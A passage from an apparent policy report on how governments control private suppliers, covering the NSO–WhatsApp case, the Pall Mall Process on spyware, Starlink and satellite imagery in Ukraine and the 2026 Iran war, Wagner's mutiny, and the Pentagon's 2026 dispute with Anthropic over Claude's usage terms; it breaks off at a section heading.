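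WhatsApp proved in open court, as no regulator had, that NSO's customers did little more than enter a phone number, while NSO's system chose the method and delivered the spyware. NSO had long described itself as a supplier that sold a tool and left its use to the customer. The US Commerce Department had explained its 2021 listing of NSO in a few sentences and did not publish its evidence. WhatsApp had records from its own servers, and its civil lawsuit entitled it to demand NSO's documents and question NSO's staff under oath. NSO also admitted that it had developed another way in through WhatsApp after the lawsuit began. According to court papers, a one-year licence cost up to $6.8 million, and NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse, which suggests that a vendor can refuse individual customers when it wants to.

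In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and a little over $167 million in punitive damages. The compensation was small because it covered the time WhatsApp's staff had spent responding to the attack, not the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had hacked, who were not parties to the case.

The small compensation also undid the punishment. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the jury's figure was about 376 times. Hamilton found it excessive in October 2025, as Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported, and allowed nine times:

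9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

NSO therefore owed about $4.4 million in all, less than the top price of a single licence for a year.

The injunction that came with the ruling was a greater threat to NSO. It permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. Billions of people use WhatsApp, which makes it one of the most useful ways into a phone. NSO appealed, arguing that the order endangered the company's survival and its chances of selling to the US government.

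The injunction was still in force in June 2026, when WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking it. Meta had disrupted phishing messages, which try to trick people into opening malicious links, and linked them to NSO, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

Hamilton refused the request in October. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that the company associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain in detail how the investigator recognised those signs, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. The judge said that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence, and that the evidence it did present was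 not clear and convincing.

Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing security information. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". The problem is real, but a court can hardly punish a company on evidence it has no chance to examine. Independent experts studying the detection methods in confidence might help, if both sides trusted them.

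### The Pall Mall Process

American blacklists and lawsuits have little effect on vendors that avoid the United States. In February 2024 Britain and France invited governments, companies and campaigners to Lancaster House in London to start the Pall Mall Process. The short declaration from the meeting, included in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), committed the participants to further talks. The process covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that includes spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in software flaws.

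A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced a code of practice for states, which 27 countries now support. The Pall Mall Process code is voluntary, and it defines irresponsible use as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace without proper safeguards, or that is inconsistent with international law. States that support it say they will:

- weigh the risk of repression when they decide on export licences, and license each sale for a specific user and a defined, lawful purpose;
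- keep a record of how officials authorise their own hacking, and have a court, legislature or other independent body review it;
- assess the vendors they buy from on human rights and security;
- offer victims a way to complain and seek redress.

The drafters softened many of these promises with phrases such as "as appropriate". More than a dozen of the practices commit states only to "exploring opportunities" to act, for example by excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins on governance of hacking tools* points out that the code does not prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware. The code also does not require them to tell a software maker when they buy or use a flaw in its product.

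Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 governments at a conference endorsed them, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Under the guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support where there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but they need only "consider" remedies for victims.

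The hacking guidelines, like the Montreux Document on military contractors, were written for governments. Private security companies later signed their own code, and ICoCA monitors its members. Only governments endorsed the hacking guidelines, which have no penalties and no monitoring body. Any pressure on vendors will have to come from the agencies that buy the tools and the officials who license their export.

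Campaigners had asked for more, including compulsory kill switches that would let a vendor disable a customer's system. Starks (2026) reports two further criticisms in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wanted enforceable law and binding conditions on government purchases. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, thought the final text balanced security and human rights better than earlier drafts, but said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out the code.

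Vendors might still follow the guidelines to win contracts, as security companies joined ICoCA to guard embassies. But few of the governments involved have the market power to make this happen. Recorded Future found that fewer than half of the code's signatories used commercial surveillance tools, and fewer still were home to a major vendor. Most vendors are based in Israel, Italy and India, and of these only Italy had signed.

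### Korzak's three obstacles

The many measures against spyware have achieved little. Korzak, a specialist in international cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, blames three features of the trade that each new initiative leaves in place.

Most spyware vendors are private companies that publish almost nothing, and licensing decisions are secret too, so officials design policies with little data and cannot tell afterwards whether they worked. This secrecy badly weakens blacklists, which identify companies by name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Entity List, issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies that listed organisations own. It suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then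 a listed vendor's unlisted subsidiary can generally buy American goods that its parent cannot. The rule covers every kind of listed company, and the suspension was not aimed at spyware.

The Indian hacking-for-hire company Appin shows how slowly names reach the list. Lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary to blacklist it only in September 2026, according to a story on Techdirt's *entity list* page, almost three years after a Reuters investigation described its work.

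Governments buy spyware, license its export, host the vendors and are also supposed to regulate their own use of it. Korzak expects them to restrain themselves only if they come to see restraint as beneficial.

The third obstacle is that nobody has defined legitimate use. States insist that police and intelligence agencies sometimes need to break into phones, particularly since encrypted messaging made older wiretaps less useful. This rules out a simple ban and requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable hacking. The Pall Mall code uses "responsible", "lawful" and "legitimate" without explaining how they relate. James Shires's permission test cannot distinguish a justified police operation from persecution, since neither has permission.

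A definition would also have to satisfy countries that cannot build these tools. Korzak warns that these countries may see limits on sales as an attempt by richer states to keep the capability for themselves. Some participants in the Paris talks complained that Britain and France wanted to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own industries.

### Immigration agents and American owners

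Two recent cases bear on Korzak's second obstacle, the conflict of interest between governments as buyers and as regulators. In September 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with the American subsidiary of the Israeli vendor Paragon for Graphite, which can secretly take control of a phone and collect its messages, photos and location. The price was $2 million (Shaw, 2026, *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*). Within weeks the Biden White House paused the contract to check whether it complied with Executive Order 14093.

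Paragon was in some ways the kind of vendor the order was meant to encourage. It advertised that it sold only to democracies, and it ended its Italian contracts in early 2025 after its spyware, Graphite, was found on activists' phones and a journalist's phone was also targeted. The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners had agreed to buy Paragon in December 2024, which weakened any objection to foreign control. But the Italian affair was also evidence that a foreign government might misuse Graphite, the risk described in the order's second condition.

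The Trump administration lifted the pause at the end of August 2025 without publishing its reasoning. In July 2026 Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still asking ICE to explain the purchase (CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*). Shaw reports that Peters also asked whether agents had used the spyware inside the United States. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar then asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, for a wider review of federal hacking of Americans' devices (Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans*).

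The government's checks on its own use of spyware are weak. The agency that wants the spyware judges whether it is too risky, its superiors can overrule a pause, and a senator learns of the decision afterwards and has to ask for the reasons. Agents may still have had good reasons to use Graphite against drug traffickers or smugglers, with a judge's approval.

In the second case, NSO itself was sold. The company confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had bought control of it for tens of millions of dollars. The film producer Robert Simonds led the group, and David Friedman, President Donald Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became chairman. The Entity List did not prevent the sale, because buying a company's shares is not an export. NSO remained in Israel under Israeli export licensing.

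American owners give Washington more leverage over NSO, as the Lawfare article on spyware investment predicted, but they can also make Washington more willing to forgive the company. NSO now had a well-connected chairman and hoped for American contracts, which gave it both a reason to behave better and a better chance of getting off the blacklist. It was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. The dispute with Meta that month does not settle whether the new owners changed NSO's conduct, because the judge found the evidence insufficient but did not clear the company.

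Korzak's argument fits both cases, with one qualification. The United States was willing to hurt vendors whose products foreign governments had used against American officials, and blacklisting NSO cost the company real money. But the United States was less restrained when an American agency was the customer.

### The market at the end of 2026

Most of the measures have lasted, though the government has loosened its practice more than its rules. NSO is still listed after its change of owner, the executive order remains in effect under a new president, and the Treasury has reversed only some of its Intellexa designations.

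Nobody can measure the market's total size, and the growth of the Atlantic Council's dataset partly reflects better research. Prices for individual companies are more informative. Investors valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019 and paid a small fraction of that in 2025. Paragon, which was not blacklisted, reportedly sold for $500 million, with up to $400 million more if it met its targets. Blacklisting lowered the value of the listed companies, but investors still paid well for the same capability elsewhere.

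Ownership has therefore moved towards the United States, and some sales have moved to countries with little scrutiny. Recorded Future expects the industry to split, with some vendors adapting to the rules of the Pall Mall countries and others avoiding them by settling in new hubs. It also warns that hacking tools spread beyond the customers who buy them. Russian state hackers, attacking through Mongolian government websites, have used exploits that NSO and Intellexa had used earlier.

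## 2022–2026: states at war that relied on private suppliers

A state at war often depends on its private suppliers, so it matters who can stop the supply. The US government, by contrast, could blacklist NSO Group because it didn't need the company's product. In Ukraine, a foreign government could cut off satellite images because it was paying for them, and one businessman could limit the army's internet service. Russia's army controlled the ammunition of the mercenaries who fought beside it. In the Middle East, the US government restrained imaging companies that relied on its contracts.

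### Satellite images for Ukraine

Ukraine had no working high-resolution imaging satellite when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and three companies filled much of the gap. The American company Maxar (renamed Vantor in 2025) took the sharpest optical images. In the first week, newspapers around the world published its pictures of a roughly 60-kilometre Russian column north of Kyiv. Planet Labs photographed the whole country almost daily, but in less detail. The Finnish company ICEYE supplied radar images.

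Many of the American pictures cost Kyiv nothing because the US government had bought them and shared them through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), an online portal run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Under an earlier name, the NGA bought up the Ikonos images of Afghanistan in 2001. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that the portal has more than 400,000 users, including those in over 55 partner countries.

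In early March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe said that intelligence sharing had also stopped, Arab News reported. Ukrainian forces lost access to the portal the next day, a military source told Seyler (2025) of ABC News. The NGA confirmed the suspension and cited the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. American and Ukrainian negotiators agreed on 11 March to end the pause. A day later Ukrainian users began to receive emails restoring their accounts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

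For those six days Ukraine lost access to satellite images that Washington had paid for. Its forces had used them to choose targets near the front and deep inside Russia, according to *Maxar restores Ukrainian users' access to GEGD satellite images* (2025), a notice on a Ukrainian government site. Only access through the portal stopped. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that nobody had stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine, and Kyiv could still buy images from them directly. Maxar said that its other customer programmes had not changed and that each customer decides how to share what it buys. Washington needed no regulatory power, such as shutter control, because it was only closing guest accounts on a service it owned.

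Kyiv could not replace the portal in six days, but it already had other sources. In August 2022 a charity run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula spent about 600 million hryvnias (roughly $16 million) donated by the public on the use of one ICEYE radar satellite over Ukraine and a year's access to the company's other satellites. Germany later paid for more ICEYE images. France said during the pause that it was still sharing intelligence.

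The effect on the fighting is hard to isolate. Russian troops retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, that same week, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause. But Russian forces had already been cutting Ukraine's supply road to the town. The wider intelligence pause also probably hurt more than the loss of the portal, since commercial images cannot warn of a missile launch.

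After the suspension, Ukraine relied more on Europe. President Emmanuel Macron said in January 2026 that France now provided two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, a figure that nobody outside the two governments can check. Ukraine also kept using the American company, Vantor. NEWSru.co.il's *Украина сможет получать спутниковые снимки ситуации на фронте вдвое быстрее* (2026) reports that Vantor said in November 2026 that it had shown it could deliver images to Ukraine's military within seven minutes of a request. The suspension had more effect on other governments. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that companies like Vantor saw more interest from countries that wanted their own satellites and data.

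### Starlink in Ukraine

On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers working for Russia disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister used Twitter to ask Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, for dishes for the company's satellite internet service, Starlink. The first lorryload arrived on 28 February, and by that autumn Ukraine had about 20,000 dishes. Ukrainian units used the service to talk to headquarters and to send drone video to artillery crews.

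SpaceX, the US aid agency, Poland and private donors shared the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service. No public agreement set out where the service had to work or what the Ukrainian army could do with it, so SpaceX decided both. People still dispute what it decided in 2022.

| Episode | On the record | Reported or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea, September 2022 | Musk says he refused an emergency request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, where Russia's fleet was, so as not to be complicit in a major act of war | Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first said that Musk had switched off working coverage, so that Ukrainian naval drones lost contact. Isaacson then corrected this: the area was already dark, and Musk declined to change that |
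| Kherson, late September 2022 | SpaceX called the report inaccurate | Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three unnamed people, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive. At least 100 dishes went dark, and an encirclement of Russian troops stalled |
| Payment, autumn 2022 | Musk said publicly that SpaceX could not pay indefinitely, then that it would carry on | CNN reported a letter in which SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, at close to $400 million for a year |
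| Drones, February 2023 | SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones | Neither side has said exactly what SpaceX blocked |

In Crimea, SpaceX declined to extend its service into occupied territory, a limit that a customer can plan around if it knows about it. Musk also argued that American sanctions on Crimea prevented the extension, and said he would have obeyed an order from the president. The alleged cut to a working service during the Kherson attack would be far more serious, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the order. Musk has repeatedly said he would never turn off Ukraine's dishes.

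On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret. In July the New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new dishes and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Bloomberg later put the price at $23 million.

The contract transferred control over where those dishes worked from Musk to the US government. Ukraine could now plan an operation without wondering whether SpaceX approved, but it still depended on US consent. The contract did not cover most of Ukraine's dishes. In March 2025 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said his government was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service and would look for another supplier if SpaceX proved unreliable. Reuters had reported a few weeks earlier that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting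 off Starlink if Kyiv refused a deal on minerals. Musk called the report false.

Sikorski had few suppliers to choose from. The obvious alternative was Eutelsat's Franco-British network, which had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine in April 2025, according to the company's chief executive. Dependence on Starlink also carried technical as well as political risks. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the entire front had lost service.

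SpaceX was slow to cut off Russian troops. Ukrainian military intelligence said in February 2024 that they were using Starlink dishes, which they could get through middlemen in other countries. SpaceX could not easily tell a Russian dish from a Ukrainian one a few hundred metres away. It solved much of the problem in February 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry registered the dishes it knew to be legitimate and SpaceX blocked the rest. Ukrainian officials reported that Russian units lost their connections within days. This depended on a government that could vouch for its own users, and SpaceX has no such partner in many places. In November 2026, Militarnyi relayed a Washington Post report, based on one source, that Iran had used Starlink to direct troops and strike drones against the United States when its ordinary communications failed.

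### Wagner's mutiny

Wagner sold combat services. It began with the Russian government's approval, although Russian law does not allow private military companies. Its men first fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and later in Syria, Libya, Sudan, the Central African Republic and Mali. The government denied any connection for years. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose catering companies fed the Russian army, did not admit until September 2022 that he had founded the group.

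By then Russia was short of infantry, and Prigozhin was touring prisons to offer convicts a pardon in return for six months at the front. That December, American officials estimated that Wagner had 50,000 men in Ukraine, 40,000 of them prisoners. The group fought mainly for the city of Bakhmut, where Prigozhin later said about 20,000 of its men had died.

A force that size needed shells, aircraft and transport that only the state could provide. In February 2023 Prigozhin publicly accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. In May he filmed himself in front of rows of corpses and threatened to pull out of Bakhmut. He said the army then promised him more shells. The army could restrict Wagner's supplies at any time, but it could not risk cutting them off completely until Bakhmut was taken.

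Wagner announced on 20 May that it had captured the city. On 10 June, Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with the defence ministry by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of Wagner. He refused, and on 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several military aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the capital before Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko.

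Three days later President Vladimir Putin said the state had fully financed Wagner and had spent more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) on its pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. The defence ministry said in July that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment and 2,500 tonnes of ammunition. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. Some of his fighters joined the army or the National Guard, and the defence ministry built a new force, Africa Corps, to take over Wagner's work abroad. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, while Africa Corps stayed.

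Russia held nearly every means of control over Wagner, including money, ammunition and the threat of prosecution, but it could not enforce its terms without a fight because Wagner had tanks and air defences. Absorbing the company solved that problem but removed the deniability that had made Wagner useful abroad. Governments now hold the Russian state directly responsible for what Africa Corps does.

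### Chinese pictures for Wagner and Iran

Wagner also bought satellite images without needing an American supplier. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety, a Chinese radar satellite company, and its Luxembourg subsidiary. The Treasury said that Spacety had sold radar images of Ukraine to a Russian firm, Terra Tech, for Wagner's use in combat. In April the US government sanctioned another Chinese company, Head Aerospace, for supplying images to Wagner's affiliates.

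In October 2023, AFP reported that a Wagner company had signed a contract in November 2022 to buy two Chinese satellites already in orbit, plus images on request, for about $30 million. A European security source told AFP that in May 2023, weeks before its mutiny, Wagner ordered images of Russian territory between the Ukrainian border and Moscow. If so, the Chinese seller helped a group that later rebelled against a government friendly to Beijing, perhaps without knowing it.

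Sanctions shut these sellers out of the dollar system and scared off some Western partners, but did not take the imagery off the market. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three more Chinese companies for supplying imagery to Iran. CJR cites a Financial Times report that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had published pictures of American military activity during the war.

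This is the clearest evidence on foreign availability in any of the four cases. A sanctioned mercenary group and a sanctioned state, which no American company could legally have served, both bought what they wanted in China. Neither buyer has published its accounts, so the sanctions may still have raised the price or delayed delivery.

### The Middle East goes dark

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. That day a missile killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. News organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and used videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American missile. They later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's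 *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

Planet Labs then cut back access in three steps:

- On 6 March it held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days. Customers had usually received them within hours.
- On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks, and soon applied it to all of Iran and to allied bases nearby. Al-Monitor (2026) carried the company's explanation that it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to keep adversaries from using the pictures to target allied personnel and civilians.
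- On 4 April it began the indefinite hold, which it expected to last until the end of the war, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The US government had asked for this, but only as a voluntary step, according to the email to customers that CJR quotes.

The first two steps were Planet's own decisions. The government gave no order for the third and, according to CJR, has never formally used shutter control. In 2001, news organisations threatened to sue over any such order, but they might have lost. The order would go to a satellite company rather than a publisher and, according to CJR, would largely escape a free speech claim.

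Vantor also limited access, but said it was following its own long-standing policy for conflicts, not a specific government request. Outsiders cannot check this. American defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 per cent of revenue at some operators, according to Rudich (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, and officials have confirmed that they give companies guidance about sensitive areas. A company in that position can know what the government wants without a formal request. This revenue is not guaranteed. In 2025 the White House budget office proposed cutting the money for commercial imagery, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the industry had to rely on the House Intelligence Committee to restore it.

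The restrictions also spread beyond Iran and the Gulf. Militarnyi reports that they covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and Rudich lists blank areas at Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan.

### What the restrictions cost

The dispute is over how long to delay the release of images, since everyone accepts that a recent picture of an airbase can help an enemy aim. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, praised Planet's openness but told CJR that a "two-week delay solves the targeting problem", and suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, similarly thought the hold did more to limit what Americans could understand about the war than to change anything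 on the battlefield.

Journalists objected even to a short delay. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that governments' accounts are most disputed, and pictures most useful, in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that the group could still work without recent images but would have to qualify its findings more.

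Aid agencies also lost access to the pictures, which they use to follow refugees, find damaged buildings and judge whether camps are safe. Abdel-Ghani describes a tool from 2023 that maps destruction in Gaza from free European images and high-resolution American ones. Without the American images, its users can see that a building is gone but struggle to tell what it was or which weapon destroyed it, details that matter for a war crimes inquiry. Planet promised case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest, which left the company to decide which investigations should get pictures, including investigations of its largest customer.

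The benefit of the hold is uncertain. CJR found no evidence that Iran's forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had its own satellite pictures. According to Militarnyi, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that once the American firms withdrew, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Reporters bought images from France's Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Berlin, Australia and South Korea. The hold may still have kept some images from Iran, because no rival matched Planet's almost daily coverage, but its advocates have not shown that it did.

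European suppliers were less independent than they looked. Kelevitch reports that by 13 July EU export authorities had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. *Images satellites* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that in November the EU confirmed restrictions on its own satellite images, and that an investigation documented a 24-hour delay for images of Gaza and the West Bank. The availability of foreign images therefore depends on diplomacy as well as technology. Washington could narrow the market with its allies' help, as in 2001, but it had no such influence in Beijing.

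Some members of Congress want firmer powers. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports that the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill that would stop operators from publicly sharing sensitive images that could harm national security. The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate imaging companies that work with the government. A law could be better than a quiet request if it set time limits and gave companies a way to appeal, but without those it would only make the spring's arrangement permanent.

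### Why dependence weakens a regulator

A company can be controlled through what the regulator can take away from it, but it can ignore that threat if carrying it out would hurt the regulator more than the misconduct did.

Suppose an army sends all its battlefield messages through one company, which breaks a condition of its licence and does $50 million of harm. Revoking the licence would cost the company $100 million, but the army would have to spend $300 million on a replacement and might lose a battle in the meantime. The ministry will not revoke the licence, and the company can work that out, so the condition no longer restrains it. If two rivals already carried most of the messages and replacing the company would cost the army $40 million, the threat of revocation would be believable again under the same law.

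The United States came close to testing whether it could do without SpaceX in June 2025, when Trump and Musk fell out in public and Trump threatened to cancel the company's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the space station, but took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Kris records that Senator Jack Reed also objected to Musk's control over Ukraine's Starlink service.

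Planet's position was the reverse of SpaceX's. The US government could have replaced Planet's pictures, at least for a while, with those from its own spy satellites and other companies, but Planet could not have replaced the US government. A request was therefore enough to silence Planet without a legal order, while the government was too weak to discipline SpaceX. The public has reason to worry about both cases, because no law decided the outcome in either.

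### Remedies

The cheapest protection against losing a supplier is to buy from several companies. Kris suggests that defence agencies favour programmes with multiple vendors, accepting some inefficiency to depend less on any one. Ukraine's experience supports this. It coped with the loss of the GEGD portal with help from Finland and France, but had no comparable substitute for Starlink. However, several companies under one government amount to a single supplier in a political crisis. For example, a newspaper with accounts at Planet and Vantor lost both in the same month.

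Governments can use contracts to set a supplier's obligations in advance. Kris notes that Britain has changed its procurement rules to require support for a purchased capability throughout its life, so that a company cannot withdraw during a war. Customers can also buy satellite capacity instead of images. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announced that German civil agencies would get dedicated satellite time and a data platform on European computers. This should protect Germany if Planet gives other customers priority. It offers less protection against the US government, because Planet is an American company and must still follow American law. By contrast, the Pentagon's contract dispute with the AI lab Anthropic began when the government objected to limits that the company had written into the terms.

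A contract can also restrict what a supplier shows to others. CJR reports that in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the pictures of its territory that they distribute, because it feared that Russia would use them.

Ownership gives a state more control, though rarely as much as its government claims. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which Kelevitch considers better than any that Turkey operates. The US government cannot switch them off. But ICEYE helped to make them, and the Emirates have so far learned only to assemble and test such satellites, not design them. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in August 2026 with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have military imaging satellites. French and Italian manufacturers made Turkey's sharpest one, and China launched Pakistan's. Kelevitch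 concludes that the Gulf states now depend on Finnish, Chinese and Turkish decisions instead of American policy. That may still be an improvement, since a state is harder to cut off when it has three patrons who disagree.

Full in-house capacity is the most expensive remedy, and even rich governments are moving away from it. Britain used to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on commercial satellite images and now spends millions, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How private intelligence companies became the new spymasters*. Private satellites cover more of the world more often, and officials can share their images without exposing secret ones. Kris therefore proposes steps short of state ownership. Washington could pay for a second supplier where one company dominates, or in extreme cases regulate a company as a national security utility, much as it once regulated the telephone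 monopoly AT&T.

Non-governmental customers have tried to copy the states. Common Space, a non-profit whose co-founder Bill Greer used to work at Maxar, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups. It would have to find a country outside American control to license the satellite, work out how to keep the images from people planning attacks, and raise money without relying so heavily on any government that it could not refuse that government's requests.

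## 2025–2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In the spring of 2026, American satellite firms withheld pictures because the US government asked them to. A few weeks earlier, an AI lab had turned down a government demand, and the Defense Department had blacklisted it. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.)

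American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company to bring AI into the department's work.

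The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either exclusion because Claude Gov ran on systems that the government and its contractors controlled. After delivery, Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

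### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

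Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the terms by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets on its own, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Both men stayed polite in private, but Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on such uses and spoke to the New York Times, and officials criticised the company in the press.

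Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

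Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government's response came in three steps:

1. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out.
2. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
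3. On 3 March he signed the formal designation. The department's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the department.

Hegseth's declaration on commercial activity went much further than the Entity List. It would have cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, including large technology companies that sell Claude to civilian customers. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures could cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

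The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order on commercial activity. In the California case, they also described the formal designation more narrowly, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even to write software for a military system.

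### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth used two laws at once. Congress passed both because it feared that somebody might tamper with government computer systems through a supplier, but they differ in ways that affected the outcome. According to the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
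|---|---|---|
| Passed | After a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | 2018 |
| Covers | Defence purchases for national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to reply first, unless the matter is urgent |
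| Where to sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result so far | Struck down in August 2026 | Upheld in September 2026 |

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the U.S. Code allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review action under § 4713. On 9 March it petitioned that court over § 4713 and sued in San Francisco over § 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's declaration. Both sections require an official to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

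### The California rulings

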